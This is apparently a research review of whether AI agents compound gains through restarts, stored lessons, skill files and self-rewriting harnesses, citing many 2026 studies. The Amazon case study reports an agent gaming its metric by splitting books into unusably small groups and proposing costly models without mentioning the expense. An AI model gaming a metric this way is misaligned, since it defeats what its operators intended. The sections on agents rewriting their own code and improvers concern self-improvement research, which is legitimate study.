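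Another agent did have a new idea, but rejected it because of a mistaken estimate. It corrected the estimate some turns later but still didn't try the idea, which it now considered too complex and risky.

Agents also made smaller edits as they kept working. On a rectangle-drawing puzzle from the programming-contest site AtCoder, their first edits changed around 100 lines. By the time a single agent had spent four dollars, its edits changed only a few.

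An agent can plateau because the task has little room left for improvement or because the agent is stuck. To tell these apart, Tan and colleagues took agents that had plateaued on the AtCoder puzzle and ran each for 30 more attempts in two ways. One run continued the existing session, while the other deleted the conversation and all earlier programs except the best one, which it gave to a fresh agent.

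| Set-up | Gain from continuing | Gain from restarting |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| Four separate agents | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| Four agents that can read each other's programs | 1.4% | 9.2% |

The fresh agents made larger gains, so further improvement was still possible when the others stalled. They also cost little more than half as much, because their conversations were shorter. The figures are averages of only three runs on one puzzle, and the communicating team's results varied widely.

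The paper's headline gains are larger, at up to 15 per cent over four separate agents and up to 39 per cent over one agent with the same budget. But these gains include the benefit of teamwork, because they come from a team of communicating agents that restarts three times. The 39 per cent is also partly due to bad luck in the single-agent runs, whose scores on the AtCoder puzzle varied widely. Comparing only the best run of each set-up gives a gain of 19 per cent.

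### Clearing the conversation but keeping the files

This kind of restart deletes both the conversation and the stored programs, so the experiment can't show which of them caused the harm. *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) cleared only the conversation.

They began by running eight copies of one agent on the same task. The copies levelled off at scores from 68.3 to 100.0, so most of them had stopped well short of what the model could do. The researchers mapped the programs by how similar their approaches were and found that each run mostly stayed in one small region, which the paper calls an "idea basin". The agents regularly condensed their conversations into summaries, but they still stayed in the same region.

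As a remedy, the harness makes four copies of the agent's working files at one third and again at two thirds of the budget, and gives each copy an empty conversation. After a while it keeps only the best copy. Ordinary runs scored an average of 0.45 across 11 tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. Clearing the conversation alone raised the average to 0.55, copying alone raised it to 0.57, and doing both raised it to 0.71.

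Copying matters because a fresh start often leads back to the same approach. In one run on a packing puzzle, three of the four fresh copies kept the existing approach. The fourth tried something very different, and the run finished at 93.9, compared with 84.6 for the median ordinary run. Interruption doesn't always help. On a code-breaking task, one of the 13 tasks in the main comparison, uninterrupted runs did better on average.

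*Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives the most extreme example of a conversation that continued after it stopped being useful. An existing system called CORAL made its last improvement on a graphics-processor task after 231 million tokens, but kept running to a billion. In 98 per cent of the final 1,500 sessions, the agents called no tools. CORAL restarted them, but each restart reloaded the conversation in which the agent had already decided to stop.

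Their own system never carries a conversation from one job to the next. The harness stores every program and result. An Advisor agent reads a summary of them and assigns experiments, and each Worker agent sees only its assignment, its current program and the latest feedback. On Anthropic's programming test, where fewer cycles is better, this system averaged 1,112 cycles over three runs with a billion tokens per run, while the best competing system averaged 1,276. When the Workers could read the full record and one another's programs, the result was worse, at 1,336 cycles, although that was a single run.

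This helps reconcile forgetting with folding. The harness should keep the full record, but the agent shouldn't have to work with all of it in view. Folding does both, because the model sees a few sentences per attempt in a fresh prompt and opens only the details it needs. This explanation is plausible but untested, because none of these studies compared folding directly with a complete wipe. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also found, across seven models and 36 long tasks, that reused experience sometimes helped later decisions and sometimes misled them.

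### Twelve weeks at Amazon

Most of these tasks have cheap attempts and a single score. Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, had neither advantage throughout their project. Over twelve weeks, they ran more than 220 experiments on Amazon's book recommendations, using two separate systems. In the first, one experiment took 9 to 19 hours on several graphics processors. In the second it took 6 to 52 minutes on one, but the results had to satisfy several criteria at once. Five kinds of failure kept coming back:

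| Failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile infrastructure | Eleven experiments in a row failed because the evaluation ran out of time | Repair the code before an expensive run; undo a cheap one afterwards |
| Memory decay | The agent repeated a training setting that had already failed, at least six times | Keep notes in storage that outlasts each job |
| Stagnation | Five experiments in a row changed the score by no more than 0.008 | Have a critic, or a person, suggest a new direction |
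| Ignoring cost | The agent proposed a much more memory-hungry model without mentioning the expense | The same checks as for fragile infrastructure |
| Metric fixation | The agent raised its score by splitting books into groups too small to use | Extra metrics and human review, which only partly worked |

Memory decay is close to the opposite of the anchoring that Tan and colleagues saw. The agent had explicit notes not to repeat that setting, but it did so anyway, reasoning that "this time the context is different". An agent can be too attached to its old approach and also ignore a written lesson about it.

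The remedies seem to have helped a good deal. The first system was measured by how often six suggested books included the customer's next purchase. Engineers had reached 3.79 per cent by hand, and an agent working alone stalled at 4.17. With a second agent to repair its code, it reached 5.48. The critic, which steps in only when progress stops, then told it that the problem lay in how the input represented the books. The score rose to 5.98 within three experiments and eventually to 6.90. However, Chandran and colleagues added the helpers one at a time, so each new version also had more past experiments to build on. The 6.90 was also the best result from 11 evaluation dates, which averaged 6.18.

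Nothing comparable worked for metric fixation. In 15 runs of the second system, the agent never met all three usability criteria at once. People eventually solved the problem outside the model, which the agent's task didn't allow it to consider.

### The shape of the curve

Current agents make less progress per attempt as a run goes on. Averaged over all of Tam and colleagues' single-mechanism versions and models, the speedup on KernelBench grew by 65.2 per cent in the first half of a run and 7.4 per cent in the second. Scores on the Kaggle contests rose by 41.6 points in the first half and 2.9 in the second. Part of this slowdown comes from the test's design, because every run starts from a deliberately weak solution and the easy improvements come first.

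Gains shrink more slowly with a better harness. On the neural-network tasks in KernelBench, MLEvolver's average speedup grew by 11.9 per cent between attempts 50 and 100, while AIDE's grew by 0.8 per cent and OpenEvolve's by 5.2 per cent. Restarts also help, but each one adds less than the last. The team in Tan and colleagues' study gained 11.2 per cent on the AtCoder puzzle after its first restart, 4.8 per cent after the second and 1.7 per cent after the third.

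Zhang and colleagues' system also slows down. It got Anthropic's test down to 1,149 cycles in the first quarter of its budget, then removed only 37 more in the other three quarters. They argue that the benefit of keeping Workers focused compounds, because it was 5 to 11 cycles over short stretches and 224 over a full run. That shows a widening gap between two designs, which is weaker than compounding in the strict sense, because each improvement was still harder to get than the last even with the better design.

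The scores may even overstate how good the later attempts are. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) examines agents that edit machine-learning programs and finds that their changes still look varied even as the underlying ideas become more alike. As this happens, less and less of the gain carries over to data that the agent didn't use for tuning. The narrowing of ideas got worse in a run of 1,000 attempts.

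The decline isn't smooth, and some runs improve sharply late. In *AutoPDEBench* (2026), where agents design neural networks that solve the equations of physics, a run of 30 attempts on one problem improved markedly after the tenth, when the agent found a better kind of network. On two other problems, the agent mostly made small adjustments. Zhang and colleagues' system scored 15.4 on translating a large program from one language to another after a quarter of its budget, and 45.3 at the end. It gained about 10 points in each later quarter on average, compared with at most 15 in the first. None of the other runs came closer to a steady rate. The same system was behind its best rival on all four large software tasks at the quarter mark but ahead on all four at the end, so a short test can favour a harness that does worse with the full budget.

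Working longer on a problem helps if the agent keeps experimenting. *AutoLab* (2026) found that final results on long tasks depended more on whether an agent kept testing and revising than on how good its first solution was. But agents often lack a way to tell when a line of work is finished. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that made most of its early progress with its first six hypotheses. Another 29 hypotheses brought only a few small improvements, until a person widened the range of changes the agent could make.

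*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) rates agents and past human contestants together on the AtCoder puzzle, using a system like chess ratings. The agents levelled off within runs of up to 72 hours, while the people kept improving for days and the ten best overtook both agents. Across several such contests, the strongest contestants gained faster as time went on, which is the pattern we would expect from agents if their progress compounded. If the study picked these people by their final rank, the selection explains some of that late rise. Even so, their results confirm that there was still plenty of room for improvement on the puzzle when the agents levelled off.

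Even if an agent's performance levels off within every task, it could still start higher or improve faster on each new one. Tam and colleagues emptied the skill library before every task, so their study can't show whether this happens.

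## Does what an agent learns carry over to the next project?

Experience can also accumulate across tasks, projects and even different agents. If it does, an agent with stored experience should do better on new work than a copy without any.

For a fair test, both copies of the agent need the same model, the same budget and the same tasks in the same order. The budget has to cover note-keeping, because tokens used for notes can't be used for experiments. The order matters because an agent that gets the easy tasks last will seem to have learned something. The scored tasks must also differ from the ones the agent learned from. An agent that has saved the fix for a bug will fix the same bug faster next time, but only by remembering the answer.

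Memory can also spoil a comparison by accident. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *SkillBuffBench* that repeated runs of a task are not independent if the agent can read in the second run what it learned in the first. Their planned benchmark gives each memory-free run a new workspace and memory store, and tests skills and memory separately. It has four tasks so far, from materials science and biology, and no results yet.

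None of the studies below meets all of these conditions, and those that don't meet the most important one tend to report the best results.

### EverMine: do written lessons improve later research?

The closest test comes from finance. *EverMine* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had agents search for formulas, called alpha factors, that predict which cryptocurrencies will do better than others over the next ten minutes. When an agent submits a factor, an evaluator fits it into a portfolio of at most 30, dropping the factor with the least weight if the portfolio is full. The score is the portfolio's *information coefficient*, the correlation between its predictions and the actual returns across about 60 trading pairs, averaged over time. A new factor therefore improves the score only if it predicts something the others miss.

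The researchers split the state of the research at time $t$ into three parts:

$$S_t = (\text{Hist}_t, \text{Frontier}_t, \text{Cap}_t)$$

$\text{Hist}_t$ is the full history of hypotheses, experiments, feedback and conversation. $\text{Frontier}_t$ is the current portfolio. $\text{Cap}_t$ is a set of reusable capabilities, made up of skills, tools and written procedures.

In the Fixed condition, the agent's capabilities never change, but it still reads its whole history and can change its approach at any time. In the Evolving condition, the agent can also write new skills, tools and procedures, and later revise them or switch them off. For each one, it has to record when it applies, which decision it should change, the evidence for and against it, and when it fails. One-off facts stay in the history. For example, if several factors based on price momentum predict well alone but add little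 to the portfolio, the agent could write a rule to check a new factor's overlap with existing ones before tuning it.

There were 18 long runs, half in each condition, with twelve on the model Qwen3.8-27B and six on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each run could use up to $10 of model time, 1,000 submissions and 48 hours. The agents worked with data from 2025, and the researchers also scored the final portfolios on the first half of 2026, which the agents never saw. The scores in the table are information coefficients multiplied by 1,000:

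| Model and test period | Fixed | Evolving | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 2025 | 60.9 | 61.6 | +0.7 | −1.2 to +2.7 |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | 68.2 | 68.1 | −0.1 | −6.8 to +6.6 |
| Qwen, 2026 | 88.3 | 87.9 | −0.4 | −4.2 to +3.2 |
| DeepSeek, 2026 | 100.8 | 99.1 | −1.6 | −18.2 to +13.1 |

All four intervals include zero. The top of Qwen's 2025 interval is a gain of only about 4 per cent, so a large benefit looks unlikely there. DeepSeek's three runs per condition are too few to say much. The choice of model mattered far more. Among the Fixed agents, DeepSeek's 2025 score was 7.3 points above Qwen's, about ten times the difference that writing its own capabilities made for Qwen.

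This comparison combines the benefit of the lessons with the effort of writing them. To separate the two, the researchers returned to the six Evolving runs on Qwen at the points where each had used 25 and 75 per cent of its budget, and copied the history and portfolio from each point into new runs. Half of the new runs kept the capabilities the agent had accumulated and half went back to the initial set. No run could change its set after that. The researchers ran each setup twice, for 48 runs in total. Because the new runs did not have to write the lessons, the comparison tested only whether the lessons were worth the effort of reading them.

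The accumulated capabilities didn't clearly improve the portfolio more than the initial ones did. From the 25 per cent point, the portfolio improved by 2.0 points with the initial capabilities and 1.6 with the accumulated ones. From the 75 per cent point, it improved by 0.50 and 0.54 points respectively. Both differences were within the noise, and in 5 of 12 cases the two repeats of the same comparison gave opposite results.

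One possible reason is that a lesson's value depends on the state of the research when the agent applies it. Across two batches, one agent rejected 11 of 12 candidate factors because they fell below thresholds it had set. When the researchers restored the portfolio as it was at the time and tested each rejected factor alone, four of the 11 improved it. But when they submitted all the rejected factors one after another, three of those four became harmful because the earlier submissions had already changed the portfolio. The final score fell slightly in both batches, so the agent's screening was no worse overall than letting everything through, even though it missed some good factors.

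EverMine tested whether written lessons add anything to a complete history, which the agent kept in both conditions. The result therefore doesn't show that experience is unhelpful. The lessons may have added little because the history already contained what the agent needed. Within a single task, separate records of past attempts also did better than a running summary. The lessons were used only in the research task that produced them. In a new project, the old history would be less relevant, and general lessons might matter more.

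Lessons are even harder to carry over in finance. Once an agent has found a good factor, a second one like it adds almost nothing, and a lesson such as "momentum works" loses value as soon as the agent acts on it. In much of engineering, lessons stay useful for longer. If a program needs a particular setting to compile on a particular machine, it will probably need the same setting next month.

### Phronix: large gains on familiar tasks

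Devarajan, Rajesh and colleagues (2026) work on this more stable kind of knowledge in *Phronix*. They first had an ordinary coding agent add performance tracing to a genomics program, which took 50 tool calls and 2.84 million input tokens. The agent worked out that the tracing software needed one extra compiler setting, but it saved nothing, so a second agent would have to discover this again.

Phronix is an add-on to the agent's harness. It records what the agent does and turns steps with one right answer into reusable code tools, and steps that need judgement into reusable written skills. An automatic check rejects tools that don't compile or that duplicate an existing one. When the agent fails a task, Phronix has it research the problem and try again, and allows more attempts if the agent is making progress.

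The researchers tested this on 30 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real repairs to open-source software. They compared Claude Code without Phronix, with Phronix and an empty store, and with Phronix and a store that earlier runs had filled. Each cell gives the share of tasks solved and the tokens used per task:

| | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Phronix (one attempt) | 29%, 1.47 million | 27%, 1.29 million | 65%, 1.44 million |
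| Phronix, empty store | 67%, 1.39 million | 74%, 1.24 million | 88%, 0.85 million |
| Phronix, filled store | 91%, 0.38 million | 87%, 0.40 million | 89%, 0.39 million |

With a filled store, the agents used 3.2 to 3.9 times fewer tokens than a single attempt without Phronix, and the two weaker models caught up with the strongest one. But the runs that filled the store had worked on the same 30 tasks used in the test. The last row therefore shows that an agent can use fewer tokens to repeat a repair it has made before. That is useful in a computing centre where the same jobs recur, the setting Devarajan and colleagues have in mind. The result doesn't show that anything carries over to an unfamiliar problem.

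The middle row comes closer to the right test. Each task is new when the agent reaches it, and the store holds only what earlier tasks in the same run left behind. The paper credits those earlier lessons for the higher solve rates. However, the agents without Phronix had one measured attempt per task, while those with it had up to five. If GPT-5.4 solves 29 per cent of tasks per attempt, and attempts are independent, then five attempts would solve

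$$1 - (1 - 0.29)^5 \approx 0.82$$

or 82 per cent of them, with no learning at all. Real attempts aren't independent, because a task that defeats a model once will often defeat it again, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, retries could account for much of the rise from 29 to 67 per cent. A run with retries and no store would settle it.

The token savings also depend heavily on how much of the next project repeats the last one. Suppose that a share $q$ of GPT-5.4's tasks are repeats, and that the others cost as much as they do with an empty store. The average cost per task, in millions of tokens, is then

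$$0.38q + 1.39(1 - q)$$

The filled store cuts the cost by 73 per cent if every task is a repeat, but by only 7 per cent if one task in ten is. The second figure assumes that the store doesn't help with unfamiliar tasks, which the experiment did not establish. Whole research problems seldom repeat, but many of their steps do, such as installing software or running a standard analysis.

With the genomics program, for example, the researchers gave Phronix the same tracing job, and it used a tool from an earlier run to supply the missing compiler setting. It passed all 11 correctness checks, while the agent without the tool passed six. This was a single application, and Phronix had already encountered the hardest part of the installation.

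A larger store of skills and tools is not necessarily more useful. In a run of 30 tasks, GPT-5.4 created 229 skills and tools and GPT-5.5 created 924, yet both repeated their earlier solutions equally reliably. Large stores also lengthen requests. Once there were about 1,150 tools, their descriptions took up around 95,000 tokens in every request, so Phronix now hides a large collection behind a lookup function.

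### Skills from people and skills from agents

Benchmarks of skills come closer to testing transfer, because they keep the skill separate from the task. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 87 tasks from eight fields, each with skills written by people. The contributors took the skills from public collections or their own earlier work. A skill may explain how to handle a type of problem, but it can't contain the answer to the task. The researchers tested 18 pairings of models and harnesses with and without the skills.

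The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent, and every pairing improved. The gain was largest in natural science, where the rate rose from 42.0 to 70.8 per cent, and smallest in mathematics and operations research, where it rose from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most with specialised procedures that were rare in the models' training data.

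These averages probably overstate how much skills help. The researchers excluded tasks where skills made no measurable difference, and they supplied relevant skills for each remaining task. In practice, an agent has to find the right skill among many or recognise that none fits. Dong and colleagues note that even under these favourable conditions, agents did worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks.

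Skills from public collections perform much worse. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) paired 98 public software-engineering skills with real code repositories and found that few of them helped. The best added 17.7 percentage points by supplying a procedure the agent would otherwise have left out. The worst subtracted 17.0 because the agent copied the skill's template even where the task's instructions differed. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) also describes the gains on SWE-Skills-Bench as limited, and links the losses to conflicts with the project's context.

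All these skills came from outside the agent. For the accumulation claim, agents have to be able to write good ones themselves. SkillsBench tried this with three pairings, in which the agent wrote its own skills before starting each task:

| Pairing | Change with people's skills | Change with the agent's own skills |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
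| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

The agents did worse with skills they had written themselves than with no skills at all. Sometimes they never opened the skills they had written. In other cases, writing the skills took effort away from the task, or the skills contained errors written as fact.

However, these agents wrote their skills before they had tried anything, so they had only the model's existing knowledge to use. EverMine's agents wrote their lessons from experience, and the lessons had no clear effect. Newer methods revise an agent's skills repeatedly and test them on SkillsBench. These methods are hard to compare because the benchmark's tasks have changed between versions, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns about its own results.

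### AutoSci: a memory built to last

If agents tend to write poor lessons, a harness could check each lesson before storing it. *AUTOSCI* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this as part of a memory meant to last through many projects.

AutoSci keeps two kinds of memory. Its project memory holds the current project's ideas, experiments, manuscripts and reviews, each with a status. An idea, for example, moves from proposed to testing and ends as validated or failed. Its long-term memory has linked pages on topics, papers, concepts, methods and researchers. When a new project starts, the system loads the relevant long-term pages. When work on an idea or experiment ends, it adds the reusable findings, including failures, to long-term memory. Fixed rules check the format of every entry, and a separate reviewer agent checks whether the evidence supports it. The system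 quarantines entries that fail these checks so that one project's mistakes don't spread to the next.

The system also changes its own procedures. It collects user corrections, failed experiments and reviewer comments, and looks for recurring patterns. If reviewers keep finding claims without evidence, it can propose a stricter check in the skill for writing papers. Each change creates a new version of the skill, the memory's organisation or the template for teams of agents, so people can trace what changed and why.

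These are sensible precautions, but the evaluation doesn't test whether they work. It consists of two projects, one on speeding up programs for graphics processors and one on drug discovery. AutoSci took 27.3 and 22.6 hours to produce a paper on each, and an automated reviewer gave the papers 6.3 and 5.8 out of 10. The evaluation included no run without the memory, and no second project in either field that could have drawn on the first. Qian and colleagues call it underdeveloped. The best sign of carry-over in real work is still the falling number of repairs in Meta's Auto-RecSys, which also didn't come from a controlled comparison.

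### Sharing between agents

A lesson is worth more if many agents can use it. Suppose a tool takes 10 hours to build and saves 2 hours each time someone uses it. A laboratory that keeps the tool to itself has to use it five times to break even. If 100 laboratories each use it once, the same 10 hours of work save 200 hours.

*Paper2Agent* (2025) applies this idea to the scientific literature by turning published methods into tools that an agent can call, so an agent in another laboratory can use a method without rebuilding it from the paper. In Phronix, a store can also be shared along with a project's code, and agents can contribute skills and tools to a common collection after a scan for private information. Phronix leaves memory out of this collection because it is too specific to one project.

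Some people go further and argue that science compounds because of the links between researchers. They think progress depends on how fast a result reaches others, how much gets lost on the way, and how easily others can check it and build on it. Making one researcher ten times more capable would then speed up science by much less than ten times, because results would still move through the same slow channels. Shared tools would improve those channels directly.

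I find this persuasive about where large gains could come from. But the example of the 100 laboratories describes a one-off saving multiplied by the number of users, which is accumulation. The gains compound only if the laboratories use the saved hours to build more tools, and the next tools arrive sooner as a result. None of the studies above tests this argument.

Sharing also depends on someone checking what gets shared. *SkillsBench* counted about two million skills in community collections, and if most are like the 98 in SWE-Skills-Bench, an agent that picks one at random will gain little. Unlike written advice, a tool made from a published method can be checked by running it on the paper's data, where available, to see whether it reproduces the paper's results.

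Skills may also work less well when moved to a different model family. Devarajan and colleagues report this from experience, and say it happens because a skill reflects the kind of instructions that work best for the model it was written for. They haven't measured how much is lost.

### Can notes hold what a scientist learns?

The main objection to the idea that agents can accumulate knowledge in stored files is that the most valuable things researchers learn can't be written down. In *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”*, Timothy B. Lee describes giving ChatGPT nine paragraphs of an essay he wrote in 2012 and never published. It correctly named him as the author, but it couldn't point to anything specific that identified him.

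The model had *tacit knowledge*, which is knowledge someone can use without being able to explain it. Lee argues that models gain this kind of knowledge only in training, after which their weights stay fixed. People keep gaining it as they work. A scientist who runs experiments for a year develops hunches about which results look wrong and which ideas are worth trying, and many of those hunches never make it into a notebook. An agent can carry forward only what it can put into words or code.

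The investor Marc Andreessen has praised new agents because "your agent is just its files", which means an owner can replace the model and keep everything the agent has learned. Lee sees this as the weakness. He compares such an agent to an office that gets a different temporary worker every week. Each worker has good general training and spends hours writing notes for the next one, but nobody stays long enough to develop a feel for the job. He thinks fixing this will require at least an overhaul of how agents work, and possibly a new kind of model.

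Lee would predict EverMine's results, in which agents wrote careful lessons, with evidence and conditions attached, but did not perform better as a result. SkillsBench is harder for him to explain, because skill files written by people raised pass rates by 16.6 points on average, and by much more in natural science. Text can evidently carry a good deal of expertise, but agents seem to have difficulty writing such text. Lee could reply that this supports his view, because the people who wrote the skill files had years of practice first and then put part of what they knew into words.

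In the comments at Understanding AI, the newsletter that published the essay, one reader who works with scientists wrote that deep insight is a tiny part of the job, which is mostly collecting data, and that reproducing published work, for instance, shouldn't require new insight at all. Another reader answered that reproducing an experiment often depends on tricks that the original laboratory never wrote down, so someone has to fly out and demonstrate them. But some useful experience is easy to write down, such as the compiler setting that Phronix saved. An agent needs no feel for the subject to use that setting, and wastes hours without it.

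The most serious reply to Lee came from another reader, who argued that AI systems can learn both by taking notes while they work and by having developers later retrain the model on everything it has accumulated. Retraining could make much deeper connections than note-taking. It also answers Lee without rejecting his premises, since models acquired tacit knowledge through training in the first place. The open problems are choosing which experience to train on and getting the model to draw the right lessons without forgetting other things. These were comments on an essay and were not backed by experiments.

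Retraining would also mean that gains accumulate in the model's weights rather than in skill files. A new skill file can help with the next attempt within minutes, but experience reaches the weights only after a training run. The gain would then depend on training compute and on whoever controls the model, and the harness would mainly collect data. EverMine, Phronix, AutoSci and SkillsBench all kept the weights fixed. EverMine's 18 long runs total about 530 hours of research, and the experiment shows that the agents' own written lessons from that research helped them little. It is still unknown how useful the same 530 hours would be as training data.

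## Can agents improve their own harness, and does that speed up later improvement?

A harness is a program, so an agent that can write programs can rewrite its own harness. A lesson in a skill file helps only when the agent retrieves it, but a change to the harness can affect everything the agent does afterwards. That might include its next change to the harness, so improvements could compound without any new training.

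### Two results that look alike

Systems of this kind have a harness that solves tasks, such as repairing software, and an *improver*, the agent that rewrites that harness. An improver can make a harness better many times without getting better at improving it. Later improvements become larger or quicker only if the improver itself gets better. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) uses the word "recursion" only for agents that revise their own improvement procedure.

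A simple experiment separates the two cases. Take the original improver, $I_0$, and the improved one, $I_1$. Give both the same model, the same starting harness $h$ and the same budget, and let each improve $h$ as far as it can. The gain from improver $I$ is

$$G(I) = S(h_I) - S(h)$$

where $h_I$ is the best harness that $I$ produced and $S$ is the score on tasks that neither improver worked with. If $G(I_1)$ is greater than $G(I_0)$, the system has become better at improving.

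Both improvers need to start from the same harness because easy improvements come first. A system that has already gone from 20 to 50 per cent will probably gain less from its next round, even if its improver is now much better.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives a formal version of this test. A system shows "positive recursive gain" if a successor it helped produce can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. The paper calls this recursive improvement only if it happens across several generations. In terms of the simple test, $I_2$ must also beat $I_1$, and the gains must not shrink too fast.

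### Better harnesses from a fixed improver

Modern work in this area began in 2024 with Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS). *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes ADAS as using a fixed improver, which writes a new agent, tests it on a benchmark and uses the result to write the next one. Because the improver never changes, ADAS could not show that improvement speeds up.

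Meta-Harness is a stronger system with the same limitation. The harness is improved by Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, which can read the logs of every earlier harness. A typical run tests about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds and takes a few hours.

Access to the full logs mattered most. In a text-classification task, the median harness scored 50.0 per cent when the improver could read the full logs, 34.6 per cent when it had only code and scores, and 34.9 per cent when it had code, scores and summaries. Summaries also did little for agents working on a single problem.

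The best harness from that search scored 48.6 per cent on the final test, compared with 40.9 for the best one designed by people, and it used less than a quarter of the context. On nine data sets not used in the search, its lead was smaller, at 73.1 to 70.2.

The other two results need more caution. *Meta-Harness* reports that a harness for looking up solved examples raised accuracy on 200 olympiad-level mathematics problems by 4.7 points, averaged over five models. But an ordinary keyword search gave 3.4 of those points, and the researchers had used one of the five models to choose the harness. On TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 long command-line tasks, the new harness solved 76.4 per cent with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7 per cent for the better of the two harnesses it was developed from. The difference is one or two tasks, and the search for a better harness used the same 89 tasks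 as the final test.

The improver stayed the same throughout all three cases, so the paper does not test recursive improvement. Such a test would be easy to set up, because the TerminalBench harness is itself a coding agent and could replace Claude Code as the improver for the next 20 rounds.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine removes the separate improver. It takes its name from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are out of reach in practice, so Zhang and colleagues replaced them with tests. Their system keeps an archive of coding agents, which at first contains a single simple one, and repeats four steps:

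1. Pick a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. Have the parent read the logs of its own benchmark results and propose one new feature.
3. Have the parent write that feature into its own code, which produces a child.
4. Test the child on 10 tasks, and on more if it does well. Add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One run of 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, took about two weeks and raised the share of tasks solved from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. A second run, on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, raised the score on the full set from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and pick the best.

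These changes also worked with other models. The harness of the best SWE-bench agent raised the score of OpenAI's o3-mini from 23.0 to 33.0 per cent, and that of the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0 to 59.5 per cent. The newer Claude did no better than the older one in the starting harness and needed the improved harness to score well, which is some evidence against the view that stronger models make harnesses unnecessary.

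Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent wrote every change, as in ADAS. Its gains soon tapered off, and the self-modifying version overtook it on both benchmarks. This comparison comes close to the decisive test, since both versions had the same model, the same starting agent and the same number of rounds.

However, part of the improved agent's advantage may come from extra compute, because an agent that has learned to make several attempts can use more per round than the original. The test also covered only coding. The paper explicitly assumes that an agent that is better at coding tasks is also better at improving itself, which is plausible because rewriting a harness is a coding job. That reasoning would not apply to an agent that got better at grading essays.

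### Two systems that ran the test

Two later projects compared improvers directly. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the Darwin Gödel Machine to work outside coding. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced AIDE², in which one research agent rewrites another.

| Test | Original improver | Improved improver |
|---|---|---|
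| Hyperagents, 50 rounds, improver frozen, same starting task-solver | gain of 0.0 | gain of 0.620 |
| Hyperagents, 200 rounds, improver free to change | final score 0.610 | final score 0.640 |
| AIDE², 50 rounds | final score 0.782 | final score 0.780 |

The hyperagent in the first row is a single program that contains both the task-solver and the improver, so it can rewrite either. The researchers let hyperagents evolve on two jobs, predicting which papers a conference would accept and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They then moved the hyperagents to a new job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and froze the improver. Moving only the improver produced a gain of 0.620, compared with 0.630 from moving the whole program and 0.100 from moving only the task-solver.

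The evolved improvers had begun to keep records. One wrote code to log each version's scores and notes on what had gone wrong. For example, it recorded that version 65 had over-corrected for harshness, so that version 66 accepted 94 per cent of papers.

But the starting agent gave its answers in the wrong format, and in the median run the original improver failed to fix this in 50 rounds. The score of 0.0 therefore doesn't mean that the model couldn't grade mathematics, and much of the 0.620 reflects whether the improver got past the formatting problem.

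When both improvers could keep changing (second row), the original had nearly caught up after 200 rounds, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. If the evolved improver's advantage had compounded, the gap should have widened. A run that started from a grader built by people reached 0.700, so there was some room left to improve, though the task may have been close to its limit. The paper says its results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

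AIDE² is the more relevant of the two, because its agents do AI research. An inner agent works on tasks such as training a model or improving another agent's harness. An outer agent rewrites the inner one and keeps the new version if it scores higher on data the inner agent never sees. Every version gets the same budget per task. In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, which raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final version matched or beat that agent on four outside benchmarks.

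The seven rewrites use familiar ideas. The final version spreads its effort over five strategies and tries a different one on its best solution every five steps. It also reads a short summary instead of the full history, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks.

However, the engineers' agent wrote all seven. It remained the outer agent throughout the eight-day run, so the run shows a fixed improver producing better research agents. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran a separate "ignition test", in which they used the version from round 47 as the outer agent and compared it with the engineers' agent. Each agent had three 50-round runs from the same starting point.

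The final scores were nearly equal. The evolved agent got close to its final score after about 20 rounds and the engineers' agent after about 40, but the runs varied so much that Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. The round-47 version was clearly a capable researcher, since it had done better than the engineers' agent on two of the outside benchmarks, but it was not measurably better at improving research agents.

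Evaluating an improver takes far more compute than evaluating a task harness, because you have to run an entire search and then evaluate what it found, rather than just run some tasks. The ignition test took 300 rounds, three times as many as the original run, and still couldn't separate the two agents. Most systems therefore select agents that solve tasks well, and their designers hope that these agents will also be good improvers. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that tries to reduce this problem by judging an agent partly by its descendants. The search produces those descendants anyway, so using them to estimate how good an agent is as an ancestor takes little extra compute, though the estimate is noisy.

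Some designs let a system directly edit the methods it uses to improve itself. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can change its training data, harness and model, and can also rewrite the instructions its components use to diagnose failures and propose changes. A top-level agent revises how the system schedules this work, but nothing revises the top-level agent.

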